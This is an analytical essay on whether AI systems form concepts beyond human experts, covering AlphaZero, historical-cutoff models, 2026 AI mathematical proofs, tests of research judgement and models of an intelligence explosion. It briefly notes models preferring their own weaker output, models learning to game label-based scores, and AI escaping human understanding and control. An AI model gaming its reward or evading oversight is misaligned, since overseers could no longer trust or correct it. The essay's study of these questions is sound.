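Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack. AlphaZero's network produces a long list of internal numbers when it evaluates a chess position. The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of these numbers, so a position can contain more or less of it. They looked for simple directions that consistently separated the line of play AlphaZero's search preferred from a worse line starting at the same position.

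This produces many candidates, and most could be meaningless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that showed it. They kept the concept if the weaker version then chose the stronger version's moves more often in other positions of the same kind. To test whether a concept was new, they compared how well it could be reconstructed from the patterns the network produced on human games and on AlphaZero's own games. They kept the concept if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better.

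Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's choices in such positions, then tried new positions. All four did better after studying, although they had only examples and no verbal explanation.

With only four players, the size of the improvement means little. Some of it may have come from practice, or the players could have just learned to expect unusual moves. The test for novelty is also indirect, because a concept can fit human games poorly even if some grandmaster has had the idea. Still, people have studied chess for centuries, and these players, who were among the best in the world, learned something from a machine's games. This is good evidence that a network can form useful concepts that experts lack.

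AlphaZero is much weaker evidence about language models, because it could test every idea by playing. The sceptics' main argument is about models that learn from human writing.

### Could a model have discovered relativity?

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who study strategy and management, made that argument in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024). They imagine a language model trained on everything written by 1633, the year the Inquisition tried Galileo. Nearly all of those texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe, so the model would too. In their view, a language model uses how often people say something as a proxy for whether it is true, while a scientist can hold a belief that most existing evidence seems to contradict and look for new evidence. Another of their examples is the Wright brothers, who worked on powered flight when many experts thought it was impossible or very distant.

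Felin and Holweg's argument is right about the model's default answer. But by 1633 the model could have been trained on Copernicus, Kepler and Galileo himself, and it should continue a Copernican treatise as a Copernican would. Rewards for correctly predicting where the planets would appear could also have shifted the default towards Kepler's ellipses. The argument is strongest when a theory is in no text and nothing yet rewards it.

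Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing this case by training a model only on text from before a cutoff such as 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The model would have many of the ingredients. Special relativity dates from 1905, mathematicians had worked out how to describe curved space, and Einstein had argued in 1907 that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, which would provide a check on the model's theory. Other physicists had the same ingredients and only Einstein built the theory from them, which is a reason not to dismiss a success as recombination.

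The test is difficult to run fairly. A later preface to an old book, or a wrong date in a library catalogue, can let newer knowledge into the training text. The questions can also give away the answer, because someone who knows it also knows which hints to give. And developers usually turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant with the help of modern models, which were trained on text about relativity and can pass that knowledge on.

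Several teams have built models with historical cutoffs. In December 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich and elsewhere announced Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters whose earliest cutoff is 1913. It is meant to let historians question a model that has no hindsight. In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931. They found that some knowledge of later events had leaked in despite their filtering.

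They also asked talkie to write Python programs after seeing a few examples in the prompt, a task no one in 1930 could have described. It managed only very simple ones. In one case, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter, it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus to a minus. That applies an old idea, undoing an operation, to unfamiliar material. This is far short of a new theory of gravity, but these models are tiny by current standards, so their failures are weak evidence of what a frontier model with the same cutoff could do.

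A more direct test is whether today's models can discover things that today's experts don't know, as they recently have in mathematics.

### Learning more from less

A frontier-sized model trained only on historical text would also run short of data. Einstein read only a tiny fraction of what had been published by 1911, while language models need trillions of tokens to become good at physics. If a new concept has to come from a few odd observations, this difference in how much reading they need could matter a great deal.

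The essayist Gwern offers an explicitly speculative explanation in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. Gwern first rejects the common answer that people receive far more data than models do through their eyes and ears, because most of that input is repetitive and people born blind or deaf often have normal reasoning ability. Gwern also rejects the answer that children choose what to learn efficiently, which is hard to reconcile with a child watching the same video hundreds of times.

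By a very loose estimate, the brain has the equivalent of 100 trillion parameters, about a thousand times as many as GPT-3, and it learns from far less data. From this, Gwern hypothesises that brains learn in a way that makes large, rough changes and prevents them from memorising much. They perform poorly for years and then settle on general rules, somewhat as the network in the modular addition experiment did. Current language models retain an enormous amount of detail but generalise less well. This would fit the fact that people forget most of what they read, while a model can sometimes recite a page after seeing it once.

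The modular addition network supports only part of this. It moved from memorising to a general rule under a penalty on large parameters, but it needed thousands of passes over the same data, whereas Gwern proposes relatively few training steps, with very large models and a small, varied set of text. Gwern suggests trying this with several trillion parameters and testing the result on arithmetic and on images designed to fool networks.

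It is also unclear how much models and people differ in learning once a model has finished pretraining. Gwern points out that networks often learn about as well as people when both get the same small amount of data, and GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than most people to master a new game. That comparison leaves out both what the model had already read and what the people had learned before playing.

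## Have models surpassed the best human researchers?

In 2026, AI systems solved problems that the best mathematicians had worked on for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis. When a mathematical problem is precisely stated and a program can check the solution, models now often succeed where the best human researchers have failed. It is much less clear that they have formed concepts that mathematicians lacked. In research that only people can judge, models still do worse than specialists.

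### Points in the plane

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2n. Erdős showed that the number of pairs in a carefully scaled grid grows slightly faster than any fixed multiple of n, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture.

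Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the OpenAI model's solution the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

The counterexample relies on a shape in a high-dimensional space. Few mathematicians had looked for a counterexample, and even those few would probably not have attempted such a tedious construction without some sign that it would work, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Jacob Tsimerman, who contributed to a companion paper, thinks models have an advantage here because they can explore difficult routes for longer without getting overwhelmed. Several of the experts OpenAI consulted said that a proof that Erdős was right would have been far richer mathematically.

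### Fluids that break down

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven Millennium Prize problems. One is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where some quantity such as the speed becomes infinite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) proves that it can.

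OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step against the axioms of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

The company's researchers started the effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that they ran roughly 10,000 agents, at a cost in the millions of dollars. The proof took 88 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). If every agent ran the whole time, the total was about 100 years of continuous work.

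An important part of the idea came from people. The official problem allows a smooth outside force to push the fluid. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa realised that this force alone might be enough to make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent about a year on this approach with the help of Anthropic's models. On 15 August they proved that the Euler equations, a simpler version without friction, break down.

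OpenAI's proof also concerns a fluid under an outside force. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that Buckmaster suggested the company's model may have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. Either way, people thought of using the force before the agents made the strategy work for the harder equations. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

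### Four thousand problems

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems from all over mathematics. People did little beyond choosing the problems. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, which told it to deliver a full solution even if the problem was "open". The blogger Zvi (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the average solution took about three hours' worth of compute.

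OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof. Only 127 of the solved problems came with code that a computer can check, so the release as a whole deserves a little less confidence than those 127 solutions.

The most celebrated of these results concerns prime numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which assigns a value to almost every point on a plane. The points where the value is zero determine how evenly the primes fall along the number line. Riemann conjectured that all of these points, except some well-understood ones, lie on a single vertical line.

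Mathematicians already knew that these zeros lie inside a vertical band with Riemann's line down the middle. Before October, they could rule out zeros only in a sliver along each edge of the band, and the slivers get thinner higher up the plane. OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros in a strip of constant width along each edge. This was one of the few problems that took more than one prompt. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that the proof would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics.

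### Multiplying tables of numbers

The obvious way to multiply two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Larger matrices can be divided into blocks, and applying his method to smaller and smaller blocks lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Later work lowered it to about 2.37. Many researchers expected it to reach 2, the lowest possible value because the answer has n² entries.

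The October release contained a method with an exponent of 2.25. On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, so the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Andreas Maier's article *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026) reports that outside researchers have re-proved the faster method and that the exponent has a Lean proof. For matrices with a million rows, lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 would cut the number of operations by a factor of about five if everything else were equal. According to the commentary Zvi collected in October, nobody had found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

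The November proof had to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has invented, whereas showing that a faster method exists requires finding only one. The proof also contradicts what most experts had written. A model that treated popular views as true, as Felin and Holweg expected, would have kept looking for ways to reach 2.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean that prove the Riemann hypothesis and its generalised version, which extends the statement to a wider family of functions. The next day the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof.

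Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the five main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors. A kernel can't verify that a formal statement matches the intended theorem, so the Waterloo check also lists the five statements and explains why they are the right ones.

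The proof derives from one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar statement about a simpler number system. Stepanov's method bounds the number of points of some kind by building a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so there are at most 1,000 points. If the polynomial is zero ten times over at each point, there are at most 100 points. Mathematicians check this count, called the multiplicity, by differentiating the polynomial. The method fails at this step for ordinary whole numbers, because they can't be differentiated.

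Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift replaces one unit of multiplicity. A sum over the primes up to X needs a chain of about √X lifts, so a sum over the primes up to a million needs about a thousand. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, describes the rest of the argument. The chains help give an upper limit on certain sums over primes, the limit rules out zeros to the right of Riemann's line, and a known symmetry then rules them out on the left. According to the guide, the difficulty is in the first step.

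Alpöge writes that he had the pair combine two quite different ideas, one of them already new, in a simplified setting. He then steered the pair to the corresponding case for whole numbers. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. His example of Claude's contribution is the length of the chain, √X, and he recalls tens of comparable moments. He admits he has little mastery of the functions used in the later parts. His summary of those parts paraphrases one that Claude wrote, and he warns that it may make no sense.

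OpenAI's model also contributed to the proof. Alpöge recognised an argument among the company's results as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. He had prepared for this problem since he was a student, and he saw how to use the argument. Another model then did most of the rest in under six weeks. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* gives Alpöge's timeline, which starts with that construction on 6 October and ends with the full proof on 16 November.

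Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a press report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* The proof is therefore good evidence that Alpöge would not have succeeded this year without Claude, but not that Claude would have succeeded alone.

### New concepts or familiar tools?

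Solving a problem, combining known tools and creating a theory are different achievements. Mathematicians value theories most, because a single theory explains why many statements are true and makes new questions possible. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* gives the example of negative numbers. Until someone came up with them, there was no way to subtract three from two.

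The 2026 proofs solve problems, and at least some of them combine known tools in ways that no person had managed. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford found many familiar ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof that people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. The number theorist Ana Caraiani has stressed that the Riemann proof rests on structures people built. It uses theta lifts, Galois representations and Iwasawa theory, which were developed over decades.

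That is true, but almost every great human proof also rests on structures that other people built, so it doesn't tell us whether Claude added a concept of its own. It does rule out the idea that a model rebuilt number theory from nothing.

There are some signs that the proof contains newer ideas. At first glance, Keating thought that the full Riemann proof used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann one. If using a chain of lifts in place of multiplicity works on other problems, it could well become a named concept, as the mathematical group did. James Maynard, a Fields medallist also at Oxford, thinks it is too early to say how much of the proof is a deep conceptual breakthrough and how much uses existing techniques.

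The unit distance result is the clearest case so far of people learning a method from a language model's proof. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that within a week, mathematicians had adapted the proof's central technique to disprove another major conjecture. Grandmasters learned from AlphaZero in a similar way, but the mathematicians' success is easier to verify. However, a technique that works on two problems is far less general than a theory.

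In March, before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports this remark and Tao's more recent suggestion of 2050 as a date for an AI-assisted proof. Alpöge's account fits a new connection between Stepanov's method and theta lifts. If that is right, the proof meets Tao's standard without containing a new theory. Alternatively, the problem may have needed less novelty than experts believed, because existing tools could do more than anyone had had time to discover.

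### Solving without understanding

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the Riemann proof, says that mathematicians know it is correct but don't know what it is. Rubinstein's human-readable guide, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. The central inequality still depended on thirteen statements that the guide didn't prove.

Tao has argued that mathematicians should care less about being first to prove something and more about digesting proofs. He thinks the most valuable part of that work is giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Maynard expects that the Riemann proof could rank among the pinnacles of mathematics once people understand it (The Algorithmic Bridge, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

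De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, so the Lean files don't qualify. Even if we define "proof" that way, the hypothesis would still be true, and a machine would still have found the route to it. But their complaint has some force as a point about abstraction. Good concepts usually make arguments shorter, so an enormous argument makes one suspect that its author worked through many steps without finding the concepts that would have shortened it.

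### Stamina, breadth or insight?

The size of the Riemann proof is poor evidence either way. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge first mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, then said that the figure was a joke and that the Lean was "full of garbage". *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real draft at 60,000 pages. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, some colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. This was less than half a percent of the original's length, so nearly all of the original was unnecessary.

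Claude's work on a related problem in August is better evidence of stamina. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's zeros lie on Riemann's line, and Anthropic announced that Claude had raised this bound to 67.2%. Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work, with 60 copies of itself vetting them, according to Scientific American. A person who needed a month to test each idea would have spent 54 years on the failures. The 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes are also evidence of stamina.

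But stamina doesn't explain the October results very well. A mathematician who has worked on a problem for ten years didn't fail because they lacked another three hours, even if a model does far more reasoning in that time than a person does. Breadth seems to explain many of the results better. A model has read the literature of every field, whereas a specialist may need years to learn one neighbouring field well enough to use it. Even Alpöge, who tried as a student to learn every tool the Riemann hypothesis might need, didn't know some of the tools the proof relies on. In the experiments of Abreu and colleagues, a small model combined two facts that no single author knew. The 2026 proofs may combine whole theories in the same way, although with much more reasoning in between.

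Stamina and breadth don't fully explain the choice of √X. No textbook contained that answer, and Alpöge presents it as a one-line suggestion. He adds that, in hindsight, it could hardly have been anything else, which people often say about good ideas. It is an example of real insight, but the only public account of it comes from a delighted co-author who works for the company that makes Claude, so it would help to see the transcript.

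A person may have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI. On the same day as Alpöge, the independent mathematician Alessandro Masullo released a draft of more than 900 pages, which he wrote without AI over almost 12 years. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considers it credible and without major gaps, and says that its approach is completely different. Masullo himself calls it unfit for submission. If the draft holds up, human concepts were enough to prove the hypothesis, and the models mainly added speed.

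There is strong evidence that models have superhuman stamina and breadth, but the evidence for superhuman abstraction, meaning useful concepts that the best experts had not formed, is limited to one reused technique and one promising chain of lifts. That is still more than sceptics expected in 2025, and this assessment could change considerably once mathematicians have understood the proofs.

### How often do models succeed?

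A list of triumphs says little about ability without the number of attempts behind it. These are the counts available for 2026.

| Set of open problems | Size of the set | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems OpenAI gave its model | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% |
| A ranking of the top 500, October release only | 500 | 90 | 18% |
| The 100 most discussed, six months to December | 100 | 32 | 32% |

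Only the first row gives a success rate for problems that a model is known to have tried, and the 372 in that row include some partial progress. OpenAI hasn't published the list of failures, so nobody outside the company can check whether they have something in common. The 9% success rate should be compared with that of people, who had solved none of these problems.

The last row comes from *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis by the LessWrong author djbinder, who ranked problems by how often papers mention them. People and machines together resolved more of the top 100 in those six months than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any previous year was four.

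The share rises with fame, which is surprising if famous problems are the hardest. The table is weak evidence, though, because the rankings differ and the periods don't match. Famous problems also attract more compute, as Navier–Stokes did, and people have already built more tools for them.

djbinder also tested the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which may require only a long search. The suspicion was natural in the summer. After the unit distance result, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture during the World Cup final in July, as Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* recounts. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

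All these counts are biased in the models' favour. An open problem is one that people have failed to solve, so any success on it looks superhuman. The counts can't reveal kinds of mathematics that people do easily and models do badly, which may include choosing which problems to work on. Nearly all the problems here came from people, and Alpöge praised OpenAI's staff for the "good taste" behind its results. In an open letter that more than 8,000 of their colleagues had signed by October, 28 Fields medallists warned that using open problems to test new models could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions.

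### Work without an automatic checker

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. In November, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

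The models failed by reusing existing ideas, settling for their first attempts and struggling to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A junior researcher with these habits would need close supervision. However, two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement more directly by asking models which was better in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with the paper's estimate of 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

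On 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tries. The best model's 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the newer models haven't necessarily got worse. The shortfall from 77% is too large to be luck. However, the test measures agreement with experts, who may share a preference for whatever is fashionable in a young field. A model with better judgment than the experts would lose points for disagreeing with them, though nothing suggests this happened.

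*Research acceleration* gives OpenAI's October figures for tasks that its own researchers delegated. These look better, with agents succeeding on 46% of tasks of two to four hours. But success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

### Where the gap comes from

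Weak abstraction seems an unlikely explanation for all this, since related models can work in the most abstract parts of number theory. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI's mathematical results came from an unreleased model stronger than GPT-6 Astra, while Epoch tested public models. But public models are also very good at mathematics, and a general weakness in abstraction should show up there too.

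Poor judgement describes the failures better. In August, Claude discarded 650 ideas before it found one that worked, whereas the models in Epoch's trial stopped at their first attempt. A checker or a careful reader can find the broken step in a failed proof, but a dull analysis has no broken step to find. More attempts only help if the model can tell which is best, and a model that prefers its own output to better work can't. Poor judgement might also explain why the models reused old ideas, since trying a new idea is risky for anyone who can't tell good ideas from bad.

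Judgement is most likely weak because of the training signal. Developers can reward a model for a correct proof millions of times, but they have no easy and reliable way to score a well-chosen question or a clear explanation, and no program can confirm that a reader has understood. The Riemann proof is a natural experiment, because the field, the problem and the model family stay the same. Claude produced an argument that six different kernels accept in its shortened form, but the written version was so bad that Alpöge wouldn't publish it. The shortening also fits this explanation, since a program can count lines and confirm that the theorems still hold.

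Checkable answers clearly help, but they aren't the only thing that makes a task easy for a model. On OpenAI's delegated tasks, the agents did much better at monitoring training runs than at work on serving code, even though programs can test code fairly well and deciding whether a run looks healthy takes some judgement. Serving code may simply be harder, or may depend on unwritten knowledge of the company's systems.

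If the training signal is the main cause, models should improve at research judgement once developers find a good way to score it. Developers could use experts' labels, but 92 pairs are far too few to train on, and a model can learn to game a score based on such labels. Waiting to see which projects succeed would give a more accurate score, but it would take months or years for each project.

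## What would logarithmic returns mean for forecasts of superintelligence?

Models have already passed the best mathematicians on many precisely stated problems, so forecasters also want to know how far ahead they could get, and how soon. If ability grows with the logarithm of effective compute, and effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, then ability rises by the same amount each year, with no sudden leap beyond people. But AI could also speed up its own development, and if that feedback is strong enough, ability could still grow explosively despite logarithmic returns.

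### The road to an IQ of 1,000

The LessWrong essay that argues for logarithmic returns compares the curves of AI tests with those of IQ questions and estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds roughly 50 IQ points. It therefore forecasts that going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases (900 / 50), or nearly two decades at the current pace.

The essay's author doubts that so much compute is available. Ordinary chips could become only about five orders of magnitude more efficient before reaching the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit of information. The author would be surprised if better algorithms added much more than another five. The remaining eight would have to come from building and powering more chips. Data centres already use about 1% of the electricity supply, so more chips could provide perhaps two without dramatic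 economic growth. That makes about 12, six short of the target.

Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could get around the heat limit. The author imagines a swarm of them around the Sun, using all of its energy output. The swarm might provide 25 orders of magnitude more computation than today's AI chips, which would add about 1,250 IQ points. Allowing loosely for better algorithms and quantum computing, the author puts the ceiling for the whole solar system at an IQ of around 2,000.

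The physical limits are real, but the allowance for algorithms is a guess. Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate that algorithms improved by more than four orders of magnitude between 2012 and 2023 alone. The exchange rate is just as uncertain, and the essay's range is 25 to 100 points.

| IQ points per tenfold increase | Tenfold increases needed to gain 900 points | Points gained from 12 tenfold increases |
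|---|---|---|
| 20 (the top of TrackingAI's range) | 45 | 240 |
| 25 | 36 | 300 |
| 50 | 18 | 600 |
| 100 | 9 | 1,200 |

At 100 points, an IQ of 1,000 fits comfortably within the limits. At 20, models would never get near it.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* measures ability in standard deviations among the people in a profession. It estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute brings a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations (18 points on an IQ scale), along with three times as many copies of the model and 1.25 times the speed. Its evidence includes GPT-4's exam results, which suggest a gain of about 1 standard deviation, and the correlation between brain size and IQ, which suggests 2 to 6. The brain figure is the least reliable because the correlation doesn't show how much a larger brain would raise a person's IQ.

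The rate could also change. In *The Scaling Paradox*, published by Forethought, Ord pointed out that people learn to think without reading the entire internet, so methods that scale much better than today's may exist. If someone found one, the estimates of 18 orders of magnitude and two decades would both be wrong.

An IQ of 1,000 is also hard to interpret. IQ scores rank people on a bell curve, which would put the highest score among eight billion people at about 195. A score of 1,000 is 60 standard deviations above the average, so it makes no sense as a rank. The essay instead extends the S-curve for single questions, on which 50 points multiply the odds of success by 81 and 100 points by about 6,600. If one mind has an even chance of solving a problem, a mind 100 points higher fails about once in 6,600 tries. This gives a score of 1,000 a definition, but nobody can write and calibrate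 questions for the upper part of the scale. In a later discussion, the author conceded that the analogy with IQ was unjustified but still defended the logarithm.

Training data may run short well before physical limits become a constraint. By the essay's estimate, 18 orders of magnitude more compute would require a billion times as much data, some of it better than anything people have written. In mathematics and programming, models can produce such data themselves because a program can check it. In geology, someone has to collect observations or run experiments, and a more capable model can't speed up geological processes. The author expects the AI of the early 2030s to reach an IQ of perhaps 300 to 500 in mathematics and programming, but to be less impressive in other subjects. These numbers are uncertain for the reasons above, but models in 2026 already showed a similar unevenness across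 subjects.

### Three ways for compute to grow

All of this assumes that effective compute grows at a constant rate. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Whether logarithmic returns would prevent one depends on how strongly better AI speeds up further progress.

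Let C be effective compute and let ability be I = ln C. The speed at which ability rises, dI/dt, then equals the growth rate of C, which is (dC/dt)/C. Consider three possibilities:

1. C grows at a constant rate g. Then dI/dt = g, and ability rises in a straight line.
2. The growth rate of C is proportional to ability. Then dI/dt = kI, so I = I₀e^(kt), and ability grows exponentially. This would happen if research went twice as fast whenever the AI doing it became twice as able.
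3. The growth rate of C is proportional to a power of C. Then dI/dt = kC^p = ke^(pI), and the solution is I = −(1/p) ln(pk(t* − t)), where t* = 1/(pkC₀^p). Ability reaches infinity at time t*. This could happen if more effective compute runs more AI researchers, who then find further improvements.

Suppose effective compute starts out growing tenfold a year in all three cases. In the second case, ability starts at 10, measured in orders of magnitude of C. In the third, each tenfold increase in C makes growth 12% faster, so p is 0.05. The table shows how many orders of magnitude C has gained, which is also the number of equal steps ability has risen.

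| Years | Constant growth | Growth proportional to ability | Growth proportional to a power of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 12.3 | 22.1 |
| 8.6 | 8.6 | 13.6 | 40.1 |

For the first few years, the last two columns would be hard to distinguish using noisy data. But the last one reaches infinity after about 8.7 years. About six months before that, it passes 25 orders of magnitude, the essay's estimate for computers around the Sun, so some physical limit would have to stop the growth.

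Taking the logarithm can turn an exponential into a straight line, but the essay's author accepts that it would not remove a true singularity, a point where growth becomes infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) makes the general point that if a quantity goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm.

Ord nevertheless thinks that singularities are harder to reach than such equations suggest, because the equations treat feedback as instantaneous. An AI has to take time to design, train and test its successor. If each round takes at least a month, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, so ability stays finite however much each round adds.

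The rounds would have to keep getting shorter, as they do in a toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI researchers run on the computers they improve, so each doubling of computer speed halves the time needed for the next. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Each doubling raises the logarithm of speed by the same amount, so the logarithm also grows without limit within those four years.

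Nobody expects building chip factories or training models to become instantaneous. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over research, settle into a much faster exponential, and level off at some limit. If ability is the logarithm of the quantity he describes, ability would rise steadily during the exponential phase, but much faster than it does today. That could still be dangerous, because if AI made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

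### Can AI research outrun its own difficulty?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked what returns an AI would get from reinvesting its intelligence in making itself more intelligent. He proposed that each side of the debate write down its return-on-investment curves so that others could check them against history. This history included human evolution, Moore's Law and the progress of chess machines, according to *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013), an announcement from MIRI, the paper's publisher.

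*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) names François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, among the critics of the idea that AI could rapidly pass beyond human understanding and control. These critics hold that basic constraints or diminishing returns would prevent this. The philosopher David Thorstad also opposes the idea in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis".

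Economists have since written down curves of the kind Yudkowsky asked for. A common starting point, applied to AI software, is

dC/dt = δL^λC^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is how productive it is. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If the hardware stays fixed and AIs do all the research, more efficient software lets the same hardware run more AI researchers. L is then proportional to C, and the growth rate of C is proportional to C^(λ−β). Progress explodes if λ is greater than β, which is the third case above, and slows down if λ is smaller.

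Researchers usually state the condition for an explosion as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. The calculation only requires AIs to become more numerous, not more intelligent, so logarithmic returns to intelligence don't affect it. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on becoming smarter.

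Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows. If so, the first AIs that can fully automate AI research might create dramatically better ones within months, without new hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a new estimate and compares it with earlier ones.

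| What the estimate measures | r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Mainly the cost of running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Four of the five ranges include 1, so they are compatible with both an explosion and a slowdown.

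Tadepalli argues that an explosion also requires AI to take over the tasks that only people can do, and to do so quickly enough, because those tasks will hold up the rest however cheap AI labour becomes. Tadepalli estimated the speed of this automation from the growth of METR's time horizons and the lengths of METR's tasks. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. This gives a second ratio of 3.45, again with a threshold of 1. METR's newer figures show horizons growing even faster than Tadepalli assumed, but that adds little to the case for an explosion, because efficiency is the likelier bottleneck.

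Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs within plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten between sources.

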